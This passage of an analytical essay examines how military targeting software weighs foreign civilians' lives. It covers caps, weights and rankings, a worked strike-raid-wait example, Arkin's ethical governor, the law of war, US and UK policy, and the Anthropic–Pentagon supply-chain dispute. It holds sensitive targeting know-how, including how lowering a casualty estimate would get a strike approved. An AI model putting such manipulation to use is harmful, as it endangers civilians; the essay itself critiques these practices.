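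Newer methods still depend on such values. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) describes using a large language model to match interceptors to targets, with scores that reflect each target's threat level and closeness to defended assets. A designer who also cared about foreigners living under the falling debris would have to add them to the scores.

### Caps, weights and rankings

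*Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) adds the price of weapons to the standard formula in two ways, either as a cost in the total or as a limit that keeps spending below a fixed budget. Civilian deaths can be added in the same two ways.

When the budget for civilian deaths is a *cap*, the software pursues its main aim but may not choose any option whose expected civilian deaths exceed a set number. The American non-combatant casualty value worked roughly like this, except that a senior official could approve a strike above it. Under a pure cap, deaths below the limit do not affect the choice, and no military gain can justify exceeding it.

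With a *weighted cost*, the software multiplies expected civilian deaths by a weight and adds the result to its other losses. Every expected death raises the total loss, but a large enough military gain can outweigh any number of deaths.

A third method is a *strict ranking* of aims. The software optimises the first aim and uses the second only to break ties. Estimates rarely tie exactly, so the second aim may never affect the choice. Designers can soften the ranking by requiring only that the first aim reach a set level. *Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) fixes the effect that commanders want on each target, such as a probability of destroying it, and then looks for assignments that achieve this with little excess force and little collateral damage. In the paper's computations, the reduction in collateral damage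 far outweighed the loss of efficiency.

Steven Dillenburger, a US Air Force major, compares these methods for a single bomb in *Minimization of Collateral Damage in Airdrops and Airstrikes* (2012). He gives each nearby building or other object a value, which he describes as typically subjective, and calculates the risk to all of them from each possible aim point. His "lethality first" method requires a minimum chance of destroying the target and then minimises the risk to everything else. His "collateral first" method caps that risk and then maximises the chance of destroying the target.

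The 100 simulated cases used a minimum chance of success of 80 percent and a cap of 0.2 on the study's risk scale. Aiming straight at the target produced 41 percent more collateral risk than lethality first and 176 percent more than collateral first. It was also 14 percent more likely to destroy the target than lethality first and 26 percent more likely than collateral first. The cap sometimes had odd results. In one case, it moved the aim point almost 27 metres from the target, although the bomb's lethal range was 5 metres. A commander would do better to cancel such a strike, so software with a cap also needs a minimum chance of success.

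Dillenburger points out that weights and limits select from the same set of options, those where lowering the collateral risk would also lower the chance of destroying the target. In a single case, a limit on collateral risk can therefore lead to the same bomb on the same spot as a weight. Over many cases the results differ, because a weight allows more civilian deaths for a more important target, while a limit stays the same.

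### One target, three options

In an invented example, a target will kill 10 of a state's citizens unless the state's forces stop it. An air strike would succeed 90 percent of the time and kill 6 foreign civilians. A ground raid would succeed 85 percent of the time and kill 1 foreign civilian and 2 soldiers. Waiting for a better opportunity would succeed 60 percent of the time and kill 0.2 foreign civilians on average.

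The expected deaths on the state's own side are the chance of failure times 10, plus any soldiers killed. For the raid, this is 0.15 × 10 + 2 = 3.5.

| Option | Chance of success | Own-side deaths | Foreign civilian deaths | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike | 90% | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Raid | 85% | 3.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Waiting | 60% | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

A state-first system that minimises own-side deaths under a cap of 10 foreign civilian deaths chooses the strike. A cap of 3 rules out the strike, so the system chooses the raid. A cap of zero would rule out every option, even waiting, so the designer also has to decide what the software should do in that case. A person-first system that counts all these lives equally chooses to wait.

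Let *w* be the weight of a foreign civilian's life compared with a life on the state's own side. The weighted loss of life is 1 + 6*w* for the strike, 3.5 + *w* for the raid and 4 + 0.2*w* for waiting. The strike is best if *w* is below 0.5, the raid if it is between 0.5 and 0.625, and waiting if it is above 0.625. A designer who sets *w* at 0.6 gets the raid and one who sets it at 0.7 gets waiting, but few people could say which of these two weights they believed in.

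A strict ranking that puts the state's own side first selects the strike, and would do so even if it killed 600 foreign civilians. One that puts foreign civilians first selects waiting, even if failure would kill 1,000 of the state's citizens. Kasher and Yadlin's order of duties, applied as a strict ranking, selects the strike too, because the fewest citizens die that way. But Kasher and Yadlin also accept proportionality, which could still rule the strike out.

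Counting everyone equally doesn't always favour restraint. If the same target would also kill 10 foreign civilians, the totals become 8 for the strike, 6 for the raid and 8.2 for waiting, so a person-first system chooses the raid. The result also depends on how much the soldiers on the raid count. Luban thought soldiers should sometimes accept more than an equal share of the danger. In the original example, the raid beats waiting if all civilians count equally but a soldier counts for less than 85 percent of a civilian.

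Errors in the estimates can change the choice as much as the weights can. If the raid had only an 80 percent chance of success, its expected own-side losses would rise to 4, the same as for waiting, and it would kill more civilians than waiting would. The system would then not choose the raid at any positive weight on foreign civilians. If the strike would kill 3 civilians instead of 6, its total would fall to 4, and a system that counted everyone equally would recommend it. Anyone who wanted the strike could therefore get it by lowering the estimate of civilian deaths, without changing the weight.

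Even a good-faith estimate of collateral risk depends on modelling choices. In the simplest model, a bomb destroys everything within a fixed radius and harms nothing outside it. Dillenburger found that this model, which the US military used in its own estimates, gave a collateral risk 51 percent below the average of three models in which damage fades with distance.

The example also uses averages, which don't show how the deaths are distributed. If the state waits, an average of 4 of its citizens die, but this reflects a 40 percent chance that 10 die and a 60 percent chance that none do. A government that particularly fears losing 10 may decide not to wait, even if it values every life equally. And the example gives no weight to the people at the target.

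### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described an early attempt, funded by the US Army, to build such limits into a weapon. Their *ethical governor* was software that sat between a robot's decision-making system and its weapons, and it could block an attack the robot had already chosen. They named it after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe speeds.

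The governor first turned sensor data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then checked them against two lists. The first held prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and any violation blocked the attack. The second held obligations from the rules of engagement, such as a duty to attack enemy convoys. The robot could fire only if at least one obligation also applied, so it held fire by default.

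If the attack passed both checks, the governor searched for a proportionate way to carry it out. It started with the most effective weapon and tried different release positions, adding up the expected damage to buildings and expected casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. If the best position would still cause too much harm, it tried a less effective weapon.

A table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage defined "too much". It permitted no collateral damage for targets at the lowest level of necessity, a low amount for those at the second level, and even a high amount for those at the highest. Arkin's team stressed that these values were hypothetical. The design combined a strict ranking, in which prohibitions came first, with a limit on collateral damage that rose with the target's military necessity.

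The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because the law protects the cemetery as cultural property. This rule would not have applied if the soldiers had met in a field. In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which the table allowed.

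Another advantage of robots, according to Arkin, is that they don't need to defend themselves, so their designers can have them put civilians' lives above their own survival. This could remove much of the conflict over force protection. In the worked example, if machines replaced the two soldiers and performed just as well, the raid's own-side losses would fall from 3.5 to 1.5. The raid would then be the best option for any weight between 0.1 and about 3.1, so a state that valued foreign civilians at a fifth of its own citizens would make the same choice as one that valued them equally.

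The governor is a state-first design with strict limits, because it restricts the robot's actions but leaves its original purpose unchanged. It can stop a drone that is hunting convoys from bombing a hospital, but it can't redirect the drone to warn a village, even if that would do more good. The governor also depends on the robot's ability to tell fighters from civilians, which its designers called a major assumption.

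The same division appears in more recent work. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose that militaries test whether an AI system is "aligned", meaning its objectives and behaviour fit the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement set by human commanders. They treat civilian harm as something to avoid while pursuing those goals. They suggest that a system could pass if extensive tests found no violations of certain constraints, though they admit that deciding what is aligned enough is partly a value judgement. A system that always chose the strike in the worked example would pass such a test under a cap of 10 and fail it under a cap of 3.

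### Can anyone put a number on proportionality?

Many lawyers would object to any table like the one in Arkin's governor. International law scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett write in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that the proportionality calculus is "not quantifiable, but contextual". They add that algorithms handle context poorly and don't make this weakness apparent to users.

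This view is reasonable because civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the value of an advantage can change overnight. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal the morning before an enemy division crosses it and almost nothing the next day. The ICRC's commentary on the Additional Protocols leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and appeals to their common sense and good faith. Experts often disagree about particular cases, so a designer can't copy the correct answers into a table.

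A cap of 10 deaths can also make 9 seem acceptable to the people who use it, even if waiting an hour would have prevented all 9. An officer who thinks only about the cap may neglect the duty to take precautions, which applies however few people are at risk. The casualty thresholds reported in Gaza have made this worry more pressing.

The reply is that software which recommends attacks gives civilian lives some weight, whether or not anyone has stated it. If a system minimises expected losses and recommends the strike in the worked example, it gives a foreign civilian less than half the weight of a citizen. Leaving civilians out gives them a weight of zero. Dillenburger similarly argues that when troops under fire call for air support, nobody making the decision can avoid weighing possible civilian deaths against possible deaths among their own side's troops.

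He also shows that a standard of evidence can hide the weight. In his model, a pilot has to decide whether a group on the ground is a legitimate target, and friendly troops may die during the time each additional look takes. The pilot should fire once the chance of a mistake falls below the expected harm from another look divided by the harm from a wrongful attack. Suppose observers are right 75 percent of the time. If the expected harm from another look is a hundredth of the harm from a wrongful attack, the pilot fires, at the latest, when reports of "legitimate" outnumber reports of "illegitimate" by five. If it is a tenth, a lead of three is enough. A rule that specified only the number of reports would determine how much danger civilians bore for the sake of speed, even though it would look purely technical.

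A setting can also act as a hidden weight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, users of Palantir's targeting software decide how far around the target to look, which data to search and how many checks to run for collateral concerns. A school just outside the chosen radius has no effect on that check.

Engineers can look for a hidden weight by changing one number at a time. In the worked example, they could gradually increase the deaths from the strike until the system switches to the raid. If it switches at 11, it is behaving as if it counted a foreign civilian's death as a quarter of a citizen's, since 1 + 11 × 0.25 equals 3.5 + 0.25. A system with a cap of 11 would switch at almost the same point, so to tell the two apart, the engineers should also vary the harm from failure. If failure would kill 20 citizens instead of 10, the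 system with the weight switches at 13, while the one with the cap still switches at 11. The same test works on a machine-learning model that learned from past decisions and so contains no explicit weight.

But the reply is weaker than it may seem, because a single recommendation is usually consistent with a range of weights, and a system's choices across many cases may not fit any single weight. Caps and strict rankings in particular behave like weights that jump from zero to infinity. More importantly, if a system behaves as if a civilian were worth a quarter of a citizen, that value may still be wrong, and an attack that passes the test may still be unlawful.

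Both the critics' view of the law and their opponents' view of the software are therefore right. Targeting still involves arithmetic when nobody writes down a weight, and that arithmetic is harder to find and challenge. A designer can respect both views by having the software estimate the harm from each option and display the trade-offs, while a commander judges whether the harm would be excessive. Dillenburger's method for calculating the whole set of best trade-offs could support this. The commander would see that the raid would lose 2.5 more lives on the state's own side than the strike but save 5 foreign civilians, with no single score ranking the two options.

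Someone must still choose which options and harms such a display includes. The display also helps only if the commander has time to think about it. A commander with a few seconds for each target will often choose the option at the top of the screen, so whoever set the order has in effect chosen the weight.

### Harms that the formulas leave out

Expected deaths are the easiest harm to put into a formula, but the proportionality rule also covers injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects. An attack on a power station may kill nobody at the site but still stop the pumps that supply clean water, shut down a hospital's equipment and spoil food and medicine. Some people may die weeks later, and many more may fall ill, lose their income or leave their homes.

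Leaving out these effects works like a discount on civilian lives. Suppose the strike in the worked example also cuts power to a pumping station, and 5 more people die from dirty water. The strike then kills 11 civilians in total, which exceeds the cap of 10. The weight at which the raid becomes better than the strike falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If a designer had set the weight at 0.4, the formula would favour the strike if it left out the deaths from dirty water, but the raid if it counted them.

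Military models can already include the value of damage to the defender's own infrastructure, as Norkin does in his account of defending a state's critical infrastructure against air attack. A person-first designer could give the same kind of value to an enemy power station, based on the people who depend on it.

Comparing different kinds of harm would be harder. Equating a month without clean water for 10,000 people with some number of deaths requires another weight, which would be at least as controversial as the first. A designer could avoid this by using separate limits, such as a rule against any attack that would cut off a hospital's water. Such a limit is easier to explain to a commander, but a rule that protects hospitals does not protect the homes on the same pipe.

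Formulas can also omit people who arrive after the casualty estimate is made. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a report from the American research organisation CNA, notes that forces focused on a target may miss civilians moving into the area. It proposes software that monitors the surroundings and alerts the operator when someone appears. This would make the estimate more accurate under any of the three methods, but a system that gave those civilians no weight would still recommend the same attack.

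Harm can also build up across attacks that each seem acceptable. A hundred strikes, each expected to kill 3 civilians, would all pass a cap of 3 per strike but together would kill about 300 people. If each strike also damaged part of a city's electricity network, the last few could cause a blackout that was not included in any of the individual estimates. To prevent this, the software would need a running total for the whole campaign and a map of which homes, clinics and water pumps depended on which substations.

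## What laws, doctrines and contracts already require

No treaty specifies how much a foreign civilian's life should count relative to a soldier's, so a designer can't take the weight *w* from the law. But treaties, military directives and contracts already rule out some designs, and they differ on whose security comes first.

### Additional Protocol I

The UN Charter mainly protects states. It forbids force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence and recognises a state's right to defend itself against armed attack. The bloodless invasion in Rodin's argument would still violate it. Once fighting starts, IHL also applies and binds the aggressor and the defender equally.

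Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires armies to "direct their operations only against military objectives". It lets them choose which operations to mount. A commander has to show that destroying a target will bring a military advantage, but not that it will make anyone safer.

Article 51 gives civilians "general protection against dangers arising from military operations". It forbids attacks aimed at civilians, attacks meant mainly to terrify them and attacks that hit civilians and soldiers indiscriminately, and it contains the proportionality rule. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. One side's violations do not release the other from its duties. If the rocket crew uses the families in the apartment block as shields, it breaks the law, but the attacker must still count the families when judging whether a strike would be excessive.

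Article 52 protects buildings and other objects unless they are military objectives. Attackers who doubt whether a house or school is in military use must presume that it is not, and Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people. A software classifier should therefore default to "civilian" when uncertain, but the articles don't specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about people applied only if substantial doubt remained, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A British designer might therefore set the classifier to tolerate more doubt when soldiers are in danger.

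Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Attackers must take precautions when verifying targets and choosing weapons, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. This rule strictly ranks military advantage above civilian safety, which serves as the tie-breaker, but ties are more common than they would be if the advantages had to be equal.

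These articles describe a state-first specification with firm limits, much like Arkin's governor. The ban on deliberately attacking civilians is absolute, while the proportionality rule allows more incidental civilian harm as the expected military advantage grows. A state could build a person-first system and stay within these limits, because IHL never requires an army to attack. But software that minimised total deaths could recommend breaking the law, for example by deliberately killing a few civilians to frighten an enemy into surrender.

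These rules protect civilians regardless of nationality. Article 49 applies them to attacks in any territory, including a state's own land under enemy control, so the Israeli hostages and the Lebanese villagers at Manara would have the same protection. The rules take the attacker's own soldiers into account less directly. Britain declared that a precaution is feasible if it is practicable in all the circumstances, both humanitarian and military. Australia declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. On Australia's reading, the two soldiers who would die in the worked example's raid count in favour of the air strike.

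The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never joined. Both accept distinction and proportionality as binding customary law but dispute some of the Protocol's details.

Article 36 obliges states to check that new weapons are lawful before using them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that decision-support software can pass this review and still produce targets so fast that complying with the law becomes harder. The software's use may also change. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting, a change that Assaad and Dorsey think calls for a new review. They add that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality into these systems, and that doing so may not be technically possible.

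### When the state may kill outside war

Most lawyers read IHL as generally allowing a soldier to kill an enemy soldier he finds asleep, whereas police who find a murderer asleep must arrest him. The ICRC argued in 2009 guidance that soldiers should use no more force than the situation requires, which could mean capturing the conscript loading the rockets if they could do so safely. Some military lawyers reject that view.

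The stricter rule for police comes from human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids states to take life arbitrarily. The UN's 1990 principles for law enforcement officials allow intentional lethal shooting only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Under this test, a killing that benefits the state can be justified only if it also protects someone's life. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005), a case in which military police had shot dead two unarmed conscripts who had escaped from detention. It held that officers may not shoot a fugitive who threatens nobody and is not suspected of a violent crime, even if he would otherwise escape.

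An earlier case, *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), concerned three members of the IRA, an Irish armed group, whom British soldiers shot dead in Gibraltar in 1988. Officers had told the soldiers that the suspects could set off a car bomb by remote control, but the suspects had no detonator with them and the car contained no bomb. The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the officers and did not fault them for firing. But the court found, by ten votes to nine, that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong. If police relied on software that overstated the likelihood that a man was holding a detonator, a court could likewise blame the people who built or supplied the software rather than the officer who fired.

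Germany's Constitutional Court set a firmer limit in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The judges held that shooting it down would treat innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they were likely to die anyway. The ruling did not cover war, and it left the state free to shoot down an aircraft carrying only the attackers. Putting persons first can mean not choosing whom to save by counting lives, so in peacetime German air-defence software could not lawfully shoot down an airliner carrying 200 innocent passengers to save 2,000 people on the ground, although software designed to minimise deaths would do so.

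Maritime law comes close to requiring the lifeboat in the border example. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states must require their ships' captains to help anyone in danger of being lost, whatever their nationality, as far as they can without serious danger to their own ship, crew or passengers. Software that detected a sinking boat and sent only a patrol to turn it back could lead its users to break this rule.

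Governments have more freedom in surveillance. The Covenant also protects privacy, but states may generally intrude on it for national security if the intrusion is allowed by domestic law, necessary and proportionate.

States disagree about how far human rights law applies in war. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply during armed conflict, but that international humanitarian law determines which killings are arbitrary. The United States denies that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights binds it outside its territory. The legality of a drone strike abroad can therefore depend on whether lawyers classify the situation as an armed conflict, which the drone's cameras cannot establish.

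### American and British policy

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also aims to prevent *unintended engagements*, including harm to people the operators did not mean to target and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. By this measure, a weapon fails when it departs from the rules or its commander's intent, so one that kills the families in the apartment block has worked correctly if the commander lawfully accepted their deaths. The Pentagon has a separate instruction on civilian harm, but the directive itself doesn't make protecting civilians a weapon's purpose. President Trump's June 2026 order to remove barriers to deployment from the directive did not change the aim of preventing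 unintended engagements.

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required every Pentagon contract for AI services to permit "any lawful use". This clause prevents a supplier from setting stricter limits than the law does, so the military makes any choice the law leaves open. The strategy's subsection on responsible AI promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

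Britain has a broader principle, *human-centricity*, which the Ministry of Defence adopted in 2022. It requires an assessment of how an AI system will affect people, for better and worse, throughout its life. This includes foreigners and enemies as well as British troops. But the principle requires only that someone assess and consider these effects. A team could carefully study the danger to families and still build software that recommended bombing their homes. Britain also supports NATO's human security policy, but Britain's own AI strategy seeks military advantage, and its 2025 defence review calls for more autonomy to increase lethality.

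Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, criticise Britain's Ministry of Defence for giving developers far more guidance on ethics than on law. They count almost 50 paragraphs on ethical questions in its main AI publication, JSP 936, and only three on legal ones. The passages on checking that AI systems work properly don't mention legal requirements. This matters because international humanitarian law does not oblige companies to make lawful products, so a firm could spend years developing a system that Britain then had to redesign or use at the risk of breaking the law.

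Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what the law requires and tell companies early. This would help with clear rules, such as protecting wounded soldiers, but would still leave hard judgements. A wounded soldier who keeps fighting loses his protection, so software would have to detect whether he was still fighting as well as whether he was injured. Other duties are deliberately vague. For example, armies must give civilians "effective" warning when circumstances permit, but the law doesn't define an effective warning because a phone call that works in one city may be useless in another.

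### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" clause brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but sought to keep its longstanding bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still included those two bans. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

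Neither restriction would have made Claude a person-first system. The limit on surveillance protected only Americans. The limit on autonomous warfare could protect people of any nationality from a machine's mistakes, but Anthropic based it largely on what Claude could do reliably. The company was willing to support state-first military work within these limits.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the people who train a model know its weaknesses. He told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law was not enough. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. FIRE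 (2026), an American free-speech group, argued in a court brief that the US Constitution protects a developer's choice of safeguards as speech.

Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". He said a company's terms of service would never outweigh the lives of American troops. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected that its restrictions went beyond the law, and said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued more moderately that a company may criticise the government or refuse its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of software a mission depends on.

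The democratic argument is strong because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a supplier able to block an unlawful attack might also block a lawful rescue. It applies more strongly to a company that approves operations one at a time than to one that sets its terms in advance, because the government can read those terms and buy elsewhere. It also addresses only who should decide. Foreign civilians, who may face the greatest danger from an American autonomous weapon, cannot vote for either the president or Anthropic's executives.

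On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth also announced he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". Laws on such risks are meant to keep sabotaged or compromised technology out of government systems. The Pentagon used two of these laws, so the case went to two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei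 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with calling the company a hostile supplier. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor.

On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. They concluded that the President and the Secretary of War "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc,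 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces does not pose the kind of danger the statute covers.

The rulings may differ partly because the statutes do. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which fits an American supplier more easily. The judges also saw the evidence differently. In California, the government relied on an incident in which Claude refused requests from a public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to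 fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

The dispute also involved two kinds of limit. The bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems. The second kind is trained into Claude and takes effect when the model refuses a request during use. Such a refusal may protect a potential victim better than a contract can, but a soldier who didn't expect it could lose help in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit majority counted these trained restrictions among the evidence for the Pentagon's finding of a security risk. Any company that trains its own models can build in similar restrictions.

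On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now, an American company that insists on stricter limits than the law requires risks a supply-risk ban as well as the loss of a contract.

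### The UN talks and a proposed moratorium

Governments could agree on such limits themselves instead of leaving them to companies. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly affirmed by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions, that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. The resolution did not specify what existing rules require of a particular system.

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover decision-support systems.

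Human Rights Watch wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons and separate action on AI decision-support systems. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls on states to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted safeguards. These include meaningful human control, reliable and explainable systems, and limits on speed and scale that keep decisions manageable for a human user. States would also have to exclude data gathered in violation of human rights and disclose how their militaries use AI.

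The legal duty to take feasible precautions depends on the circumstances, including how much time an attacker has. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses software that shortens this time can't then cite the lack of time to excuse poor checks. This argument is convincing for a strike that planners could postpone until the next day, but weaker when rockets are already in the air and the enemy has determined how much time there is.

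A moratorium would also harm civilians if it kept armies from using AI that spots people human analysts miss. Human Rights Watch's wording might allow such a tool, since warning that a family has entered a building is different from nominating the building as a target. But a single system can do both, and its users may change its purpose, as they did with Maven.

### What "excessive" leaves open

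Even a binding treaty would probably not specify how many civilian deaths are too many. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing in the Kosovo war. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage and harm to civilians differently, and that commanders from different military traditions might also disagree in close cases. It proposed relying on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander". That standard can rule out extreme decisions, but it leaves the judgement to a profession that must also protect its own soldiers.

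In the worked example, a lawyer might reasonably conclude that the air strike's six civilian deaths are not excessive if the strike stops an attack on 10 people. Another might argue that the raid is a feasible precaution, although two soldiers would die in it. The strike, the raid and waiting could all be lawful, so the law might permit both a weight of 0.4, which selects the strike, and a weight of 0.7, which selects waiting.

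The law rules out giving foreign civilians zero weight, because attackers must take them into account. It also rules out a strict ranking that would accept 600 civilian deaths for a slightly better chance of saving 10 citizens. Between these extremes, a contract for "any lawful use" lets the military choose the weight. The military could set one openly in its rules of engagement or accept whatever weight the developer left in the software.

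## Attempts to put human security into practice

A military deciding for itself how much weight to give foreign civilians' lives would get little help from the law, but it could draw on the idea of human security. Governments and armed forces have been trying to apply that idea since 1994, and they have already met many of the problems that anyone who wants software to protect individuals before states will face.

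### Seven kinds of security

The UNDP's *Human Development Report 1994* equated security with development rather than arms. Mahbub ul Haq, the Pakistani economist behind it, wanted to measure security "in the lives of the people, not by the weaponry of the state", as Gasper (2020) recounts. The report urged governments to spend their savings from the end of the Cold War on human development, and to devote a fifth of their budgets and a fifth of their foreign aid to people's most pressing needs.

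It listed seven kinds of security:

- *economic*, meaning freedom from poverty
- *food*, meaning access to enough of it
- *health*, including medical care and protection from disease
- *environmental*, such as protection from pollution
- *personal*, meaning physical safety from torture, war, crime, domestic violence and even traffic accidents
- *community*, meaning the survival of traditional cultures and ethnic groups
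- *political*, meaning civil rights and freedom from oppression

War is one of the threats listed under personal security, which is one of the seven headings. A bomb that hit the apartment block would harm the families' personal security, and if it also burst a water main or closed a clinic, it would harm their health security too.

Governments soon split over how much of the list to adopt. Canada, under its foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy, promoted a narrow version called "freedom from fear", which concentrated on violence and other acute crises. Japan promoted a broad version that added "freedom from want". *Human Security* (Howard-Hassmann, 2012) traces Japan's choice partly to the Asian financial crisis of 1997, which had impoverished many people in the region without a war. The Canadian version also included good governance, social justice and sustainable development, so it wasn't very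 narrow either.

### Paris's objection

In *Human Security*, the political scientist Roland Paris (2001) called the idea "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness". He complained that the seven headings excluded almost nothing and that supporters refused to rank them. The scholars Laura Reed and Majid Tehranian, for example, had listed ten components of human security but insisted that none ranked above the others, because each depended on the rest. Paris replied that telling officials everything is connected does not help them decide how to spend a limited budget.

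He thought the vagueness was politically useful because it held together a coalition of medium-sized states, aid agencies and campaign groups with different aims. That coalition had won a treaty banning anti-personnel mines and was close to securing an international criminal court. A slogan can unite a coalition without having a precise meaning, but an objective function has to specify how to weigh one goal against another. Software with seven goals and no weights can't choose between a plan that is better for a town's food supply and one that is better for its physical safety. In practice a programmer will supply the weights, perhaps by setting them all to one. Equal weights aren't neutral, because the result then depends on the units, so that one closed clinic might count as much as one death.

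Paris also argued that a broad definition of human security makes its causes hard to study. If the term covers both prosperity and safety from violence, it makes little sense to ask whether poverty reduces human security, since poverty is already a loss of it. A single combined score would create the same difficulty for anyone testing an AI system. The score might rise because fewer people were shot or because the harvest was good, and the tester couldn't tell whether the software had protected anyone. Separate scores for each kind of harm avoid this problem, though someone still has to rank the harms before the system can act.

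Howard-Hassmann worries, conversely, that officials will rank the goals. Human rights treaties don't let a government choose which rights to respect, and the ban on torture holds even in a national emergency. She warns that a broad version of human security could turn these obligations into policy choices that a government may trade off against one another.

These two objections are compatible. Food aid and police patrols compete for the same money, so a designer has to rank them, but refraining from torture doesn't compete for money in the same way, so a designer can treat it as a limit that no ranking can override. Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), which includes an early attempt to apply human security to AI, concedes that trade-offs between equally valuable rights are hard to resolve. It suggests a test based on the philosopher John Rawls's work, which is whether an AI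 application gives the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. This test would settle who gets help first, but not how much danger a soldier should accept to deliver it.

### Three ways to measure it

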